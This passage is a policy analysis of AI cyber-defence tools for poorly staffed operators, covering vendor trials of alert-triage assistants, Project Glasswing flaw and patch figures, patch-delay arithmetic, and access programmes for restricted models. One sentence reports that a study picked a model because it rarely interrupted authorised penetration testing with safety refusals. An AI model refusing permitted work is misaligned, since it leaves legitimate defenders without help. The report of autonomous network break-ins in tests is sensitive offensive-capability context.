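Companies that sell the tools ran or supported most of the controlled trials. In 2023, Microsoft tested Security Copilot, an assistant built on GPT-4, on 149 novices. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that this trial was a vendor's unblinded evaluation of its own product. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a second Microsoft trial, of an agent that sorts the suspicious emails staff report.

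The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) covers simulated alert investigations using a product from Dropzone AI. Dropzone is a member of the Alliance and supported the project, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, according to IT Brief New Zealand. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a research prototype that suggests what background information an analyst should check.

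| Tool | Participants | Task | Speed with AI | Accuracy with AI | Seller's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot | 149 novices | Several security tasks | 25.9% faster | 7% higher | Ran the trial |
| Phishing Triage Agent | Analysts | Sorting reported emails | Up to 6.5 times as many real attacks found per minute | 77% better verdicts | Ran the trial |
| Dropzone AI | 148 people of varied experience | Simulated alert investigations | 45–61% faster | 22–29% higher | Supported the trial |
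| ContextBuddy | Non-experts | Deciding whether an alert is a real intrusion | 24% less time | 21.1% higher | None, a research prototype |

The time savings are large, but smaller than in the earlier invented example, in which an assistant cut the time per alert from 30 minutes to 5. If the best Dropzone result means 61% less time per alert, 30 minutes becomes about 12. The hypothetical water utility's engineer, who can spare four hours a week, would then handle about 20 of the 100 weekly alerts instead of 48. A shared team of five analysts would cover ten operators of that size, compared with 24 in the earlier example and four by hand. Models have improved a lot since these trials, so the savings might be larger today.

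For an operator that can't read most of its alerts, their order may matter more than how fast staff work. Suppose one of the utility's 100 alerts is a real attack and the engineer has time to read eight. Reading at random gives an 8% chance of seeing the attack. Software that multiplied this chance by 6.5, Bono's best figure, would raise it to 52% without the engineer working any faster. Bono found that the agent's ordering of the queue was a significant reason for the gains, along with its explanations. But the 6.5 figure applies to reported emails, and it comes from the company that sells the agent.

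Bono also found that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. For a busy operator, the greater risk is that the agent calls an attack harmless and nobody looks at it again.

It's hard to tell from these trials whether novices gain more than experts. The Copilot and ContextBuddy gains come from novices or non-experts, the Dropzone figures combine people of varied experience, and every trial used a different tool and task.

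None of the four trials was designed to test defensive AI at a clinic or waterworks with no logs and no security team. The nearest evidence from a place short of specialists is medical evidence from the two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the model's good recommendations. Non-experts in security may have the same trouble. In the ContextBuddy study, accepting the tool's suggestion led to a worse decision in a few cases.

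Trials can also overstate how much people will use a tool at work. The survey on alert screening cites a field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 in ten months, or about one per analyst every three working days. They seem to have consulted it occasionally, as they would a knowledgeable colleague, rather than delegating their work to it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied a newer AI companion in a working security centre. Analysts there chose which alerts to bring to it, and its designers changed its instructions and model during the study, so the results are better evidence of how analysts use such a tool than of how often it is right.

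### Can software do the job alone?

Clinics with no security staff need to know what share of alerts software can correctly close with nobody checking. The earlier example assumed half. None of these trials measured this share, because each paired the AI with a person.

Some evidence comes from penetration testing. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 participants who used an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 20 who worked without AI. The agent failed to get a foothold on any machine inside the test network when it ran without a person. But in December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into a defended test network without human help in every completed run.

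The comparison is loose because the two networks differed, but the choice of model probably explains much of the gap. *Beyond Automation* used the DeepSeek model partly because it rarely interrupted authorised testing with safety refusals. How much AI can do without staff therefore depends partly on which models an operator can get.

### Finding flaws without fixing them

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use its Mythos models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. In its first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table tracks the flaws found in those projects. The May figures for reports and repairs come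 from Anthropic's public dashboard, as recorded on Openwall's security mailing list (2026), and the September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | At least 2,298 |
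| Known to be fixed | 97 | 421 on Anthropic's dashboard, 202 in its detailed ledger |

Even on the higher count, the models found about ten more possible flaws for each additional repair. Many findings are minor and some are mistakes, so the backlog is less alarming than the raw total suggests. But people still have to check each one, which Anthropic calls the slowest step. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write repairs.

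Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, doubts some of Anthropic's figures. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings, of which three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a genuine flaw. Anthropic's own figures are better. Of 1,752 serious findings that it or outside security firms checked in the first weeks, 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the data "fishy" and criticises Anthropic for releasing so little detail.

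A large company can absorb such errors, but a vendor with two programmers may spend a week proving that a "critical" finding doesn't matter.

Organisations repair flaws much faster in code they own. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on Anthropic's models, patched more than 2,100 in the product's first three weeks. These organisations could do this because they employ people who know the code and can approve a change.

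Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, provided as credits for using Claude. The credits can help maintainers draft repairs faster, but they do less to ease the shortage of people to check those repairs.

### Where the repair never arrives

Three kinds of software common in weakly defended states are especially slow to repair.

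| Software | Where the repair stops | What AI can add | What protects the operator meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old plant controllers | The maker has stopped issuing repairs, or the plant has to wait for an outage | It can find flaws without seeing the source code, but can't schedule the outage | Segmentation, and no connection to the internet |
| Programs from small vendors | A few programmers must check every report and write every repair | It can search the code and draft repairs | A ministry or donor that pays for the programmers' time |
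| Unlicensed copies | The maker has issued the repair, but the ministry avoids the maker or the copy can't update | Very little | Buying a licence, or switching to free software that updates itself |

AI could find more flaws for each of these operators without increasing the number they repair. The extra findings are still useful if they lead an operator to isolate a machine it can't fix.

A published repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. By convention, software companies publish a flaw's details about 45 days after its repair. Suppose the hypothetical utility installs updates at two planned outages a year, 182 days apart. A repair released at a random moment would wait 91 days on average, and about three quarters of repairs would still not be installed when the details came out.

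Faster discovery also increases the number of open flaws. If 40 patches a year apply to the utility's equipment and each waits three months to be installed, about ten known flaws are open at any time. If better AI doubles the number of patches to 80 and the outage schedule stays the same, about 20 are open. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, has already shipped a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, according to Anthropic's May update.

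A worldwide hunt for flaws protects organisations that patch quickly but may temporarily leave those that patch last worse off. Anthropic acknowledges that this interim period is risky. But attackers have capable models too, and would find flaws even without the hunt. A state that patches slowly still does better if a repair exists by the time they do. The most useful contribution AI companies could make to such a state might be software that repairs itself, as online services do when the supplier updates them.

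### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to a group of named organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 it did not name. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators or suppliers in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of the added organisations, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. That test favours large suppliers over small operators, although a flaw fixed at a supplier also protects its customers.

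Anthropic didn't publish the list of countries. The trade publication IDM repeats a Financial Times report naming 14, among them Australia, Canada, Japan, India and eight European states. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, though the list is missing at least two countries. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) also reported India's inclusion, which shows that low average income alone did not rule a country out.

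Companies and governments spent two months lobbying for entry, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Access has widened since then. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security's scans and working with security companies to build the model into their products. Customers of these products receive a list of flaws or a suggested patch and can't instruct the model themselves. On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, all of which include its newest Mythos models.

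A utility or hospital that wants the model for defence would normally apply for the lowest level, Defense Access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes as suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. It covers incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming flaws. Organisations and individuals on paid plans can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The highest level, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government.

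Applicants to Defense Access must also have basic security in place. They need a second proof of identity at login and must replace their access keys at least weekly. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must be one that a fake website can't capture, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. The hypothetical utility, where a contractor's stolen password opens the whole plant network, would have to fix its logins before it could honestly apply. The condition is sensible because these controls would have kept out many of the intruders in the earlier cases.

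Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee entry. Under its October rules, Anthropic also considers a country's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the capability or a government compels access. It can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. With exceptions for some organisations, it requires participants to let it retain their data, which may conflict with a ministry's rules about where its records can go.

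OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly has one tier for ordinary defensive work and another for vetted teams that need specialised models. In June, OpenAI listed partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for organisations with few security resources, such as water utilities and community banks.

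That money goes to the United States first, with partner countries to follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that about 2,000 organisations had approval at the time, and that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". OpenAI has also promised every verified US government body its defensive tier at half price, and Anthropic is offering US state and local governments up to $15 million in support, as StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports. Poorly staffed operators in other countries have so far had much less help.

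### Is Africa shut out?

Gorsky argues that two "locks" keep Africa from the strongest defensive AI. The first is that American companies decide who may use their restricted models, and African governments cannot change that. The second is that African networks depend on Chinese equipment that Western governments restrict. Huawei built an estimated 70% of the continent's 4G networks. African states had good reasons to choose these suppliers, including price and financing, but the choice now makes it harder to negotiate access to American tools.

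The first of these arguments was stronger in June than it is now. Gorsky wrote before Anthropic opened its programme to general applications, and the rules don't exclude any region by name. The paper also wrongly dates the release of Mythos to autumn 2025 instead of April 2026. Africa wasn't wholly absent from the discussions either, since South Africa sits on the Financial Stability Board, which Anthropic was due to brief about Mythos, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026). But a briefing doesn't give access to the model, and an African utility that is allowed to apply could still be refused for reasons it can't influence. Anthropic doesn't seem to publish approvals by country, which would show how open the programme is.

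FinDev Gateway (2026) noted in April that Glasswing's members were mostly large American technology companies and banks, so it was unclear whether the protection would reach microfinance lenders and mobile-money operators. These firms get repairs to shared software such as Linux if they install updates, but the programs that only they use may not be checked for flaws.

Gorsky expects similar models without restrictions to spread within six to twelve months, as Anthropic also forecasts. That is too soon for new training schemes to help, so the paper recommends joining international threat-sharing arrangements, adopting safety rules that European institutions have already written, and negotiating with AI companies. The first two cost little, but a warning about an attack helps only if someone at the threatened operator receives it.

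Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a similar problem for "middle powers", countries outside the United States and China that have some influence. They can align with one of the two and offer data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, but this does not guarantee them the best models in a crisis. Chatham House would rather they coordinate by sharing information on threats, preparing joint response teams and negotiating with AI companies as a bloc, since the companies want trusted customers and a stable financial system. An existing network on AI risks already includes Kenya as well as the EU, Britain and Japan. A very poor state has less to bargain with than a middle power, so it probably gains even more from negotiating in a group.

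Developers could also choose to favour weak defenders. In 2025, policy researchers proposed "differential access", in which a developer decides who gets a cyber-capable model by weighing the model's danger against each defender's importance and ability to use it safely. Stronger models normally require more capable defenders, which would leave out the clinics and waterworks that most need help, so the proposal puts "low-maturity critical actors" in a separate category. A developer can reach them through trusted service companies or products that expose less of the model. In the strictest version, a government or developer keeps the model to itself and tests other organisations' defences for them.

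Under Anthropic's managed-service rule, a security company's staff can use Claude on a customer's behalf, and the customer receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. The customer needs no approval or AI expertise, but it still has to fix any problems the staff report.

### Public models, downloadable models and shared centres

A state that can't get a restricted model can still use public ones. Anthropic lets anyone use its public models to review code, find flaws in their own programs, patch known problems and sort alerts. Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and if that is right, exclusion does much less harm than Gorsky fears. The UK institute's tests suggest otherwise, since Mythos Preview was the first model to solve its simulated attacks. But attacking a network is a different task from reviewing code, and public models are probably enough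 for a ministry that has never searched its own programs for flaws. The ministry would still depend on a foreign company, which could withdraw its models as suddenly as Anthropic did in June.

Downloadable, or open-weight, models remove that dependence because nobody can switch off a copy an operator already has. The UK institute estimates that they usually trail the best closed models by four to seven months. If that gap held, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026.

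Running an open-weight model locally takes powerful chips, reliable electricity and somebody to maintain the machine. Gorsky reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity but 18% of its people, and Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* reports an average of 87 blackouts a year for countries in sub-Saharan Africa. An operator can rent a computer abroad instead, but then it depends on the rental company and an internet connection. Open-weight models therefore suit a national team with engineers better than a town with one engineer.

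Shared security centres solve more of the staffing problem. OpenAI is testing this approach with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves American public bodies. The pilot combines access to the models with guided training and practical help for public-sector and water-system defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. It is the closest example of what several poorer countries could build together, but the American centre already had institutions and members before the pilot began.

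A regional centre would need to pass a supplier's security checks only once, and could then serve hundreds of operators that would fail them. Under Anthropic's current rules, it would have to qualify itself and then get separate approval for each service. Its members would give up some control, because they would send their network records across a border and rely on their neighbours to keep paying. They would also all lose monitoring at once if an intruder or a political dispute shut the centre down. Each member should therefore keep at least one person who can read an alert and disconnect a system without the centre's help.

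### Which defensive uses need the least local capacity

These ratings are an editorial judgement from the trials, the repair figures and the access rules.

| Defensive use | What the operator must still do | Local capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier scans and repairs its own online service | Control who can log in | Very little |
| A supplier scans software that the operator runs itself | Install the updates | Little for office software, much more for plant equipment |
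| Software blocks a suspicious remote login | Set up the rule, and restore a login that it blocked wrongly | Little |
| A shared centre watches the network | Supply records, and keep someone on call who may cut a connection | Moderate |
| An assistant helps the operator's own analysts | Employ analysts, keep logs and check the assistant's conclusions | High |
| AI searches for flaws in the operator's own systems | Confirm each finding, repair it and keep the plant running meanwhile | Very high |
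| AI attacks or isolates plant equipment by itself | Test it safely, supervise it and run the plant by hand if it errs | Highest |

AI makes up for missing staff best when the supplier does most of the work and the operator never has to read the AI's output, and worst when it gives the operator findings to deal with, even excellent ones. A free AI scanner from a donor would mostly give the hypothetical utility's engineer a longer list of repairs. The donor might achieve more with the same money by paying the maker of the billing program to fix its code and a shared centre to watch the contractor's login at night.
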